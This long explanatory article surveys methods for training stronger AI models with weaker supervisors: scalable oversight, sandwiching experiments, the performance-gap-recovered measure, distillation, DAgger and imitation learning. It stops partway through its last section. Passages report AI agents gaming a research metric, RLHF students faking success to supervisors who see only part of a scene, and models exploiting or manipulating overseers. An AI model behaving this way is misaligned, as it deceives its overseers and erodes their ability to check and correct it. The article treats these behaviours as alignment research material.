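# Training stronger AI models with weaker supervisors, and how the methods relate to distillation and imitation

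## What it means for a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model

Most machine learning relies on a supervisor who knows the task at least as well as the model that is learning it. For example, a radiologist marks the tumours in scans, and a network learns to mark them too. The supervisor is the person, model or combination of the two that supplies the training signal, and the student is the model being trained. As models improve, the student can become more capable than the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Nobody could reliably tell whether such code does what the user intended or is safe to run, but training the assistant still requires a signal.

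Methods for training a stronger model with a weaker supervisor borrow heavily from distillation, in which a student learns to reproduce another model's outputs, though in distillation the supervisor is normally the stronger of the two. Some tasks don't depend on a weaker supervisor because a program can check the result and supply the training signal, as with code that has to pass tests. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, narrows the subject to yes-or-no questions whose true answer nobody in the training process can look up, such as whether one response is better than another, whether a statement is true, or whether a person came to harm somewhere in a long series of actions by an AI agent.

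### How a language model gets its training

Training begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The resulting base model does little beyond continuing text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush, then kept going with fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, named Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped.

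Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example has a label, which is the output the supervisor considers correct, and training makes that output more probable. In reinforcement learning, the student produces an output and receives a numerical score, called the reward. Training then makes high-reward outputs more probable, so the supervisor doesn't need to supply a correct output.

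Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets the reward from people's judgements. People compare pairs of outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The student then trains against the reward model's score. The usual link between scores and choices is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where r is the score. Equal scores give a 50% chance of either choice, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this up to deep neural networks in 2017. Their raters watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. With 900 such comparisons, in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. Someone who could never have worked the robot's joints could still recognise a backflip, so in a modest way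 this was already a weaker supervisor training a stronger student.

Much of the hope that a student can surpass its supervisor rests on elicitation, getting a model to use knowledge it already has from pretraining. Burns and colleagues reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code follows the instructions. The supervisor then only has to indicate the task, not teach it. Lambert holds a similar view of fine-tuning in general, but expects it to stay correct only for lighter fine-tuning. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and Lambert expects such shares to grow. The more a student learns during reinforcement learning, the less safe it is to assume that a weak signal only elicits knowledge the student already had.

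### What the supervisor lacks and what it can give

A supervisor can have too little skill, information or time for each judgement, and each shortage calls for a different remedy. Lack of time is the easiest to fix. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters often earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to hurry. Better pay or smaller workloads would help.

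A supervisor can be weaker than the model it trains because it sees only part of what happened. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object while watching flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same on screen as reaching for it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves conditions under which RLHF with such a supervisor must produce a student that makes its performance look better than it is, puts extra effort into making a good impression, or both. Modelling exactly what the supervisor cannot see helps in some cases. In others, the feedback fits several goals equally well, and no amount of it can show which one the supervisor intended.

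Casper and colleagues class supervisors' shortages of time and information as tractable problems, but they class lack of skill as fundamental, meaning that no improved version of RLHF would fully remove it. In one experiment they cite, people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

How much the weakness matters also depends on what the training asks the supervisor for:

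- A demonstration, the task actually carried out. This takes the whole skill, which a weaker supervisor lacks on precisely the cases of interest. Training a student to act as the demonstrator acts, without a reward, is imitation learning.
- A label. The supervisor has to know the answer but not how to produce it, and the options on offer have to include the right one. Sometimes less will do: *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses specialists who cannot name the right answer but can rule out a wrong one in their own field.
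- A preference between two outputs, which takes little effort and loses any sense of how much better one is. Suppose option A always looks worth 1, while option B looks worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, because the supervisor overlooks its merits. B averages 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons.
- A score. This keeps the size of the difference, but the supervisor needs a steady scale, and people's scales drift and disagree.
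- A critique, which says in words what is wrong. The supervisor has to find the flaw. Critiques carry a lot of information per judgement and are awkward to turn into a reward.
- A breakdown of the task into parts that someone can do or check. The supervisor must understand how the parts fit together without being able to do them all, and some tasks do not come apart.

Most of these methods ask the supervisor to judge work rather than do it, and judging is usually easier. OpenAI saw this in its work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Leike reports in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that the gap between what the company's generalist workers could write and what they could evaluate was roughly two to three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Judging therefore lets people supervise models that write much better than they do, but only up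 to a point.

### Two strategies

When the supervisor is no longer more capable than the student, researchers can improve the training signal or improve how the student generalises from it. Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes scalable oversight as the attempt to make the supervisor more capable than the student again, so that ordinary machine learning applies. The student usually helps with this. Copies of it may criticise answers, argue against each other before a judge (debate), or do parts of the supervisor's work (amplification). The other strategy accepts a flawed signal and tries to make the student generalise from it correctly. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong student trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor.

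Radhakrishnan argues that researchers should treat scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as one line of work and combine them freely, since scalable oversight changes the labels and weak-to-strong generalization changes how a student learns from them. In one of the post's examples, a person asks a model to criticise two answers, then records which answer is better and how confident they are. The reward model trains either on only the confident choices or on all of them with an extra term that rewards confident predictions. The critiques improve the person's labels, and the training method deals with the errors that remain.

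Research on oversight and research on generalization developed separately for a practical reason. A model has to follow instructions fairly well before it can take part in an oversight procedure, whereas generalization is most interesting when the supervisor is much weaker than the student. For example, a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, leaves a wide gap to study when the student is GPT-4, but it cannot usefully judge a debate.

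The strategies also fail in different ways. With better oversight, someone can in principle still check the work. Relying on generalization means trusting the model where nobody can check, which Leike calls a "leap of faith". A superhuman model could probably tell when its supervisors were doing this, and that would be a natural moment for a hostile model to turn on them. Leike would rather use generalization to validate models trained by other means, or to reduce the amount of data that oversight needs. Radhakrishnan suggests a smaller leap, which is to train the model on very hard subjects that people can check, perhaps the design of secure cryptographic protocols, and hope that what it learns transfers to an equally hard subject that they cannot check. This may be easier than going from easy problems to hard ones, though Radhakrishnan admits that it is far from guaranteed.

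Authors disagree on whether "scalable oversight" covers both strategies. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills, so any solution would count. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites this definition alongside one from 2016, which concerns making good use of limited human oversight. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses the term for amplification, debate and training on a weaker model's labels. Burns and colleagues use it more narrowly, to mean improving human supervision, and contrast their own work with it. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing methods because it separates those that improve the signal from those that improve generalization.

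### Testing the methods on models that people can still check

An experiment needs a supervisor weaker than the student and someone who knows the right answers to grade the result. One way to get both, used by Burns and colleagues, is to have a small model supervise a large one on questions with known answers. This is quick and needs no human participants, but a small model's mistakes may not resemble a person's.

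The other design is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the outcome. The researchers then revise the method and repeat, aiming for a procedure that non-experts could apply correctly the first time, with no experts to catch their mistakes.

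Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could talk to the model, a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, but could not retrain it. Existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions that often require specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes, not enough time to read a story. Each task had five participants and 100 questions per condition.

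| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored higher than the model did alone and than they did without it. They learned to reset the conversation, ask about each answer option separately, and distrust the model's arithmetic. But even with the model's help, they could not always tell when they were wrong. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy, and group votes at the scale's maximum confidence of 99% were right 81% of the time. On QuALITY, the model's help made people better calibrated. A likely reason is that QuALITY participants, who had not read the story, could ask for a quotation and look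 it up, whereas MMLU participants who did not know the law, for example, had little to check a confident legal claim against.

The result should be discounted somewhat, because Bowman and colleagues left out one participant per task who did far better unaided than the others (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY), and because they revealed the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor of superhuman work would never get. They also didn't train a student on the improved answers, so the experiment tests the quality of the signal but not what a student would learn from it. In similar later work, raters use an AI fact-checker, with expert accuracy as the target, and *Scalable Oversight: A Rater Assist Approach* identifies relying on the tool too much or too little as a major difficulty. Sandwiching will also stop being possible at some point because, as Leike notes, there will be no better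 humans left to hire.

### Performance gap recovered

For experiments with a model as supervisor, Burns and colleagues introduced a measure that has become standard. It takes three training runs. A small model trained on correct labels becomes the supervisor. A large model trained on the supervisor's labels is the student. A second copy of the large model, trained on correct labels, gives the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

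$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, then the student has closed 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its supervisor, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the flawed labels. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

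A supervisor at 88%, a student at 89% and a ceiling of 90% also give a PGR of 0.5, but the difference could easily be noise. A more serious problem is that PGR doesn't show which errors remain. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the 60% supervisor gets 40 wrong. One student might keep all 60 of the supervisor's right answers and correct 15 of its mistakes. Another might correct 30 of the mistakes but get 15 new questions wrong. Both score 75% and have the same PGR. The supervisor would approve all 25 of the first student's errors on inspection, because it makes the same ones, but it could catch 15 of the second student's. Measuring agreement distinguishes the two students, since the first agrees with the supervisor on 85% of the questions and the second on 55%. Burns and colleagues found that students trained in the plain way often agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were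 right, which can only happen if the students share some of the mistakes.

A single figure also doesn't show what kind of data the student was tested on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares reward models trained on weak labels with ones trained on correct labels. On the kind of data they had trained on, weakly supervised models using the best method did about as well as those trained on correct labels, scoring 0.11 points higher. On unfamiliar domains, they trailed models trained on correct labels from those domains by 5.45 points. Nearly all of that gap came from the change of domain, which also hurt models trained on correct labels. Weak supervision added only 0.23 points to the gap with the best method, compared with 1.15 for plain training on weak labels.

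A measure that researchers optimise can stop tracking what they care about. In 2026, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic spent seven days improving four earlier methods on small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, copies of its model Claude then took over the research and reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. The agents also gamed the measure in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production.

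## Distillation and imitation learning

The simplest way to use a weaker supervisor is to have the student copy it. Distillation, which grew out of compressing large neural networks, and imitation learning, which began in robotics, both do this. Copying is more common in machine learning than these names suggest. Christiano points out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators, although few researchers describe it that way. Reinforcement learning is the main exception. Any limit on what a copy can achieve is therefore a problem for most training on labels.

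### Distillation

Averaging the predictions of many networks works well, but such a large system takes too much computation to run for a large number of users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) therefore trained one small network to reproduce the probabilities that the large system assigns to every possible answer. These probabilities, called soft labels or soft targets, contain more information than an ordinary label. For example, a large network looking at a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times higher than it gives "carrot", whereas the label "BMW" doesn't distinguish between the two.

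Probabilities that small barely affect training, so Hinton and his co-authors flattened them first. A network computes a raw score z, called a logit, for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here τ is the temperature, normally 1. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 become about 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 4 they become 51%, 31% and 19%, and at 0.5 the top answer gets 98%. Distillation computes the supervisor's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q at the same high temperature, then minimises the cross-entropy between them:

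$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

If the correct labels are available, Hinton and colleagues add the usual loss on those labels, computed at temperature 1 and generally given a much lower weight. They also multiply the soft term by τ², because its gradients scale as 1/τ². After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. When the small network also had to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number that governed how readily the student answered "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though it had never trained on one. The soft labels on other digits had told it enough about what a 3 looks like. (The same property has a worrying side, since a student can pick up traits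 of its supervisor that nobody can see in the training examples.)

Since the supervisor in distillation is normally the stronger model, the student usually ends up slightly below it. In a speech recognition experiment, one network reached 58.9% accuracy by itself and 60.8% after distillation from an ensemble of ten, which scored 61.1%. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes experiments that held the student's size and amount of training data fixed. Improving the supervisor helped the student at first, but beyond some point it made the student worse.

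### Forward and reverse KL

Cross-entropy splits into a part that the student cannot change and a part that it can:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = H(p) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

H(p) is the entropy of the supervisor's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is called the forward KL when the supervisor's distribution comes first. Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), swaps the two and weights each mismatch by how often the student produces that output.

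The choice between forward and reverse KL matters when the student cannot match the supervisor exactly. Suppose a supervisor assigns 49.5% probability to each of two good translations and 1% to a bad one, while the student can only assign a third to each translation, or 98% to one good translation and 1% to each of the others. The forward KL is 0.36 for the even spread and 1.59 for the concentrated option, so minimizing it yields a student that produces the bad translation a third of the time. The reverse KL is 0.91 for the even spread and 0.63 for the concentrated option, so minimizing it yields a student that nearly always gives the same good translation.

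Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, favour reverse KL for this reason. A large model can phrase a response in many ways, and a small student trained to cover them all writes text that the large model would almost never write. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the two objectives are equivalent only if the student has enough capacity and training finds the exact optimum. A student stronger than its supervisor is more likely to have that capacity, in which case both objectives train it toward the supervisor's own distribution.

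### Behavioural cloning and DAgger

Behavioural cloning is the most direct form of imitation learning. It trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to copy the actions a supervisor chose in a set of recorded situations. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that each action affects what the student sees next. If a student learns from a driver who never leaves the lane and then drifts out of it, the student has seen no examples of how to get back.

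Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the student departs from the supervisor's choice, measured in situations the supervisor meets. Let T be the number of steps in the task, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the total expected cost. Then

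$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{supervisor}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

T appears twice because the student can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and that mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 10, so a student that errs once in a thousand choices might go wrong on ten steps out of a hundred. This is a worst case, but real examples come within a small factor of it. In one that Ross and colleagues cite, each output depends on the one before, so a mistake persists until a second mistake cancels it. Their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not spread.

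Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The supervisor performs the task, and the student trains on the record.
2. The student performs the task and makes its own mistakes.
3. The supervisor states what it would have done in each situation the student reached.
4. The student retrains on all the data so far and returns to step 2. At the end, the researchers keep the version that does best on validation data.

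The bound becomes

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{supervisor}) + uT\varepsilon + \text{constant}$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1 and the same ε and T, the term that grows with the length of the task is 0.1 instead of 10. The comparison flatters DAgger a little, because its ε measures errors in the situations that students reach during training, where a low error rate may be harder to achieve. The advantage also depends on recovery. If a car drifts half a metre, the supervisor can steer it back and u is small. If the car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

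DAgger also assumes that the supervisor knows what to do wherever the student ends up. This may not hold when the supervisor is weaker than the student, because the student may be halfway through a plan that the supervisor does not understand.

### On-policy distillation

A language model faces the same difficulty as the driver, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, therefore applied DAgger's idea to distillation. In their method, generalized knowledge distillation, the student writes a response, the supervisor computes its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The loss mixes fixed text with the student's own:

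$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fixed text}}[D] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{student's text}}[D]$$

D measures the mismatch between the two models and can be forward KL, reverse KL or something in between. Setting λ to 0 gives standard distillation, and setting it to 1 makes training fully on-policy, meaning the student learns only from its own outputs. With a supervisor of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million, on-policy training gave 2.1 times the improvement of earlier distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

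| Method | Who produces the training outputs | What the supervisor supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Supervisor | The action taken at each step |
| Standard distillation | Supervisor, or a fixed dataset | Probabilities for each next token |
| DAgger | Mostly the student | The action it would have taken at each step |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities for each next token |
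| Reinforcement learning | Student | Usually one score for the whole output |

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where the only feedback is who won, and on-policy distillation to having every move graded. The extra feedback saves a lot of computation. The post quotes results from the developers of Qwen3, Alibaba's model family, on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised the same model's score to 74.4% in 1,800. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of MiMo and GLM-5 also use on-policy distillation.

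Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" as a reward, arguing that a low value always means the supervisor assigns the student's behaviour a high probability, but such behaviour can still be bad. Gu and colleagues found that small students learned to repeat phrases, which the supervisor scored highly, and that the training objective favoured short responses so strongly that some students produced empty responses. To counter this, they had to sample from a mix of the student's and supervisor's distributions and correct for length.

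It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from copying the supervisor. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model as the student and examined the tokens containing its final answers to maths problems. They counted the supervisor's signal as noisy if it made a wrong answer more likely or a right answer less likely. This happened in 30.6% of cases with a 4-billion-parameter supervisor and 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter one. The measure probably exaggerates the problem, since a wrong answer can follow predictably from earlier wrong reasoning, in which case the correction belongs earlier in the response. Another experiment gives stronger evidence. They removed the supervisor and applied a fixed penalty to the 20% of tokens that the student had considered least likely. The student improved about as much as it did with on-policy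 distillation. When they made the penalty larger wherever the student was more uncertain, it reached 50.0% on AIME 2024, against 35.1% for on-policy distillation. At least in this case, much of the gain seems to be elicitation, meaning that the student could already solve more of the problems and needed to write fewer of the tokens it considered improbable.

### Why a copy should not beat its original

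The argument that copying cannot produce a student better than its supervisor rests on three premises:

- The supervisor's own output distribution minimises the loss.
- The student can represent that distribution.
- Training reaches it.

If all three hold, the student's outputs have the same statistics as the supervisor's and get the same average score on any test. The argument also assumes, usually without saying so, that people sample from the student's trained probabilities without changing them. On this argument, making the student bigger does not help, because a more capable student can represent the supervisor and learn from the training data better, which makes it a more faithful copy.

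*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for several supervisors who each label an equal share of the data. The best fit is then the average of their distributions. Its expected score is the average of their scores, so at least one supervisor does as well or better.

### Random and systematic errors

The easiest solution is to change how people use the student after training. Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and gets 30% of them wrong. If its errors are random, each label has a 70% chance of being right. A student trained on these labels minimises its cross-entropy by giving the right answer a probability of 0.7, for an average loss of 0.61. Giving the right answer a probability of 0.99 would raise the average loss to 1.39, because the wrong labels would add so much to it.

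Sampling from this student gives 70% accuracy, the same as the supervisor, as the argument predicts. But the student ranks the right answer first on every question, so always taking its top answer gives 100% accuracy. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 has almost the same effect, giving 99.98% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues prove in general that a student can outperform a supervisor in this way when the supervisor knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random.

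Now suppose the supervisor is always wrong on a fixed 30% of questions, such as those containing a double negative, and always right on the rest. The student that best fits the supervisor's labels gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 on every question with a double negative. The student's accuracy is 70% at any temperature, and more labels from the same supervisor only make it more certain of the wrong answers.

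Many real errors fall in between, and the supervisor's most common answer can then be less accurate than a random sample of its answers. Suppose a supervisor is wrong 5% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 60% of the time on the hard remaining fifth. It is right 84% of the time overall. A student that always gives the supervisor's most common answer gets all the easier questions right and all the hard ones wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. Taking the most common answer helps only on questions where the supervisor gives the right answer more often than any single wrong answer.

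These calculations also assume unlimited data. In practice, each question usually has one label, so random errors can average out only across similar questions. A student that memorises every label will reproduce the random errors on those questions too.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the effect in chess. They trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often better than the move any one of them would reliably play. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves matching the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess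 program, from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because those players' moves vary less. A 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player who does so. They also measured less variety in common positions at higher ratings. They describe a model that surpasses its training players as removing those players' errors, and say this gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

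### When training does not reach the copy

Students can beat their supervisors without any change in temperature. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained networks on the soft labels of a supervisor with the same architecture, starting each student from new random parameters. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, one supervisor had an error rate of 18.25% and its student 16.95%. The student could have represented the supervisor exactly, because the supervisor's own parameters would have done so. But the premise that training produces such a copy fails here, because the student learned a different function that classified new photographs more accurately.

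This is weaker evidence that a student can surpass a flawed supervisor than it first appears. Furlanello and colleagues report that the supervisors generally got every training photograph right, so the students saw few wrong top answers. The supervisors made their errors on test photographs, which weren't used in training. And on the easier CIFAR-10 dataset, the largest student networks did slightly worse than their supervisors.

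Researchers have offered different explanations for the gain. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) attributes it mainly to supervisors' predictions becoming less confident and more varied. One of Furlanello and colleagues' tests partly supports this. They shuffled the probabilities of the wrong answers, which removed the information about which categories look alike, and the student's error, 17.84%, was still lower than the supervisor's. They also got good results by averaging several generations of students, but *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that averaging networks trained independently from scratch worked better.

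The same 2018 paper includes an early case of a weak supervisor and a stronger student. Furlanello and colleagues used four residual networks of different sizes to supervise a DenseNet, a stronger type of network that had an error rate of 17.69% when trained on correct labels. Treating that as the ceiling gives the following values of PGR:

| Supervisor's error (%) | Student's error (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|
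| 30.05 | 24.93 | 0.41 |
| 25.32 | 18.49 | 0.90 |
| 20.88 | 17.52 | 1.05 |
| 19.08 | 16.79 | 1.65 |

All four students beat their supervisors, and two beat the ceiling, which is possible because soft labels contain information that the correct labels lack. The gap in the last row is only 1.4 points, so the 1.65 is only a rough figure. Noisy student training, a later method, distorts the student's inputs so that the student cannot simply match its supervisor.

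### Changing what the student copies

On-policy distillation makes it harder for a student to outperform its supervisor, because the supervisor corrects whatever the student generates. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used it to train a student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 with a smaller supervisor that scored 51.3%. The student's score fell to about 50%.

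Li and colleagues took a model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it with its own earlier version as the supervisor, and it lost almost exactly what it had gained. A larger supervisor from the same family lowered the student to the same level, even though this supervisor scored slightly higher than the student. They conclude that the student picks up the supervisor's way of reasoning, whatever the supervisor's test score. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that on-policy distillation only suppresses improbable tokens, since that alone shouldn't return a model to its earlier level. Perhaps suppression explains much of the gain when a student still has easy improvements to make, and copying becomes visible when the student has already made gains that it can lose.

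Feng and colleagues avoided the loss by changing the target. They compared the small supervisor before and after its own reinforcement learning, and used the difference as a reward for the student:

$$r(y) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y)$$

Here π(y) is the probability of writing response y. The reward is positive for responses that reinforcement learning made more likely. A penalty, with strength α, keeps the student close to its starting point, so the ideal result is proportional to

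$$\pi_{\text{student}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The supervisor's distribution no longer minimises the loss, so the argument that the student cannot surpass it does not apply. The same student rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, and another that began at 72.5%, far above the supervisor, reached 77.6%. Song and Zheng describe several related methods. One pushes the student past the supervisor in the direction in which the supervisor itself improved, which helps up to a point and then makes results worse. Another, on-policy critique distillation, builds the target from a weaker critic's comments.

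Feng and colleagues' result depends on the small model having trained on maths problems whose answers a program could check. Their method passed the resulting improvement on to larger models with much less compute than repeating the training would have taken. On a task where nobody can check the answers, the small model's reinforcement learning would still need a reliable reward, and any errors in that reward would become part of the difference between the model before and after training.

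## Copying the supervisor or optimising its approval

A student that imitates its supervisor also copies the supervisor's mistakes. A student that optimises the supervisor's approval, as in RLHF, searches for whatever the supervisor rates highly, including bad work that the supervisor mistakes for good.

Suppose 1% of a supervisor's own answers contain a flaw that it overlooks, and that this flaw makes an answer look better than any sound one. An invented statistic might do this. A faithful copy has the flaw in 1% of its answers. Now let the copy write n answers to each question and submit the one the supervisor rates highest. A flawed answer wins whenever the batch contains one, so the share of flawed submissions is

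$$1 - 0.99^n$$

This is 10% for 10 answers, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. The supervisor's judgement stays the same, and only the search becomes more thorough. The same search can also find good answers that the supervisor would never have written, which is why people use it.

Researchers call the harmful part over-optimisation: the rating keeps rising while the quality it should measure levels off and then falls. Quality often does rise at first, and Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give an approximation that shows why. For one small step of training,

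$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)\,A(y)]$$

where J is the student's average true quality, R(y) is the true quality of output y, A(y) is how far the flawed rating of y exceeds the average for that prompt, and η is the size of the step. As long as ratings and quality are positively correlated, training on the ratings should improve quality. But each step also changes which outputs the student produces, and a correlation measured on the old outputs may not hold for the new ones. In Ye and Benton's experiments it weakened as training went on, and quality sometimes fell even while the correlation was still positive.

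### When the student cannot make an exact copy

Perfect imitation seems to avoid all this, because a perfect copy never does anything its supervisor wouldn't do. But in *Against mimicry*, an essay hosted on the former website Arbital, Christiano argues that an imperfect copy comes with no such guarantee. Even strong students are likely to copy imperfectly, because they may be worse than their supervisors at particular parts of a task. And if many copies of the student help the supervisor, as in iterated amplification, together they may well be too capable for the student to imitate exactly.

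Christiano gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds, and it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. By many natural definitions, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Constant failure matches the person's behaviour in 5% of trials, while slow stacking never matches it because the person never takes ten seconds. Minimising the KL divergence in either direction also favours constant failure. The reverse KL is about 3.0 for constant failure and infinite for slow stacking. The forward KL improves only when the robot puts more probability on things the person does, and failing is the only one of those it can do.

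The person wanted slow, successful stacking, which appears in none of the demonstrations. A similarity measure that counted a slow success as close to a fast one would solve the problem for blocks, but the equivalent for essays or legal advice is much less clear.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes how something similar could happen with a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng. Their method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the student's, then trains the student to pass as the expert. In a video game, for example, the expert might sometimes collect a star that the student cannot learn to collect. The classifier may then use star-collecting to identify the expert. As a result, the student spends its time going after stars and scores very few points, although it could have matched the expert's score by other means. Christiano thinks the main problem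 with imitation is that copying someone's way of doing a task is often harder than doing the task.

Christiano's fallback is to maximise a rating, for example by having the supervisor score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. The slow robot would then do well, but the student would again be searching for the supervisor's mistakes. Maximising approval looks safest when the student is too weak to fool the supervisor, while imitation looks safest when the student is strong enough to copy it. Christiano expects real systems to have uneven abilities, so a student might be able to manipulate its supervisor but not imitate it.

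### Meeting halfway

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the supervisor should do the task in a way the student can copy. The proposal is a game with three players:

- Hugh, the human supervisor, always completes the task. Within that limit, he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.
- Arthur, the student, tries to make its work look like Hugh's. It has no other aim.
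- Eva, a second model, sees both pieces of work and guesses whose is whose. Eva scores 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur scores the opposite.

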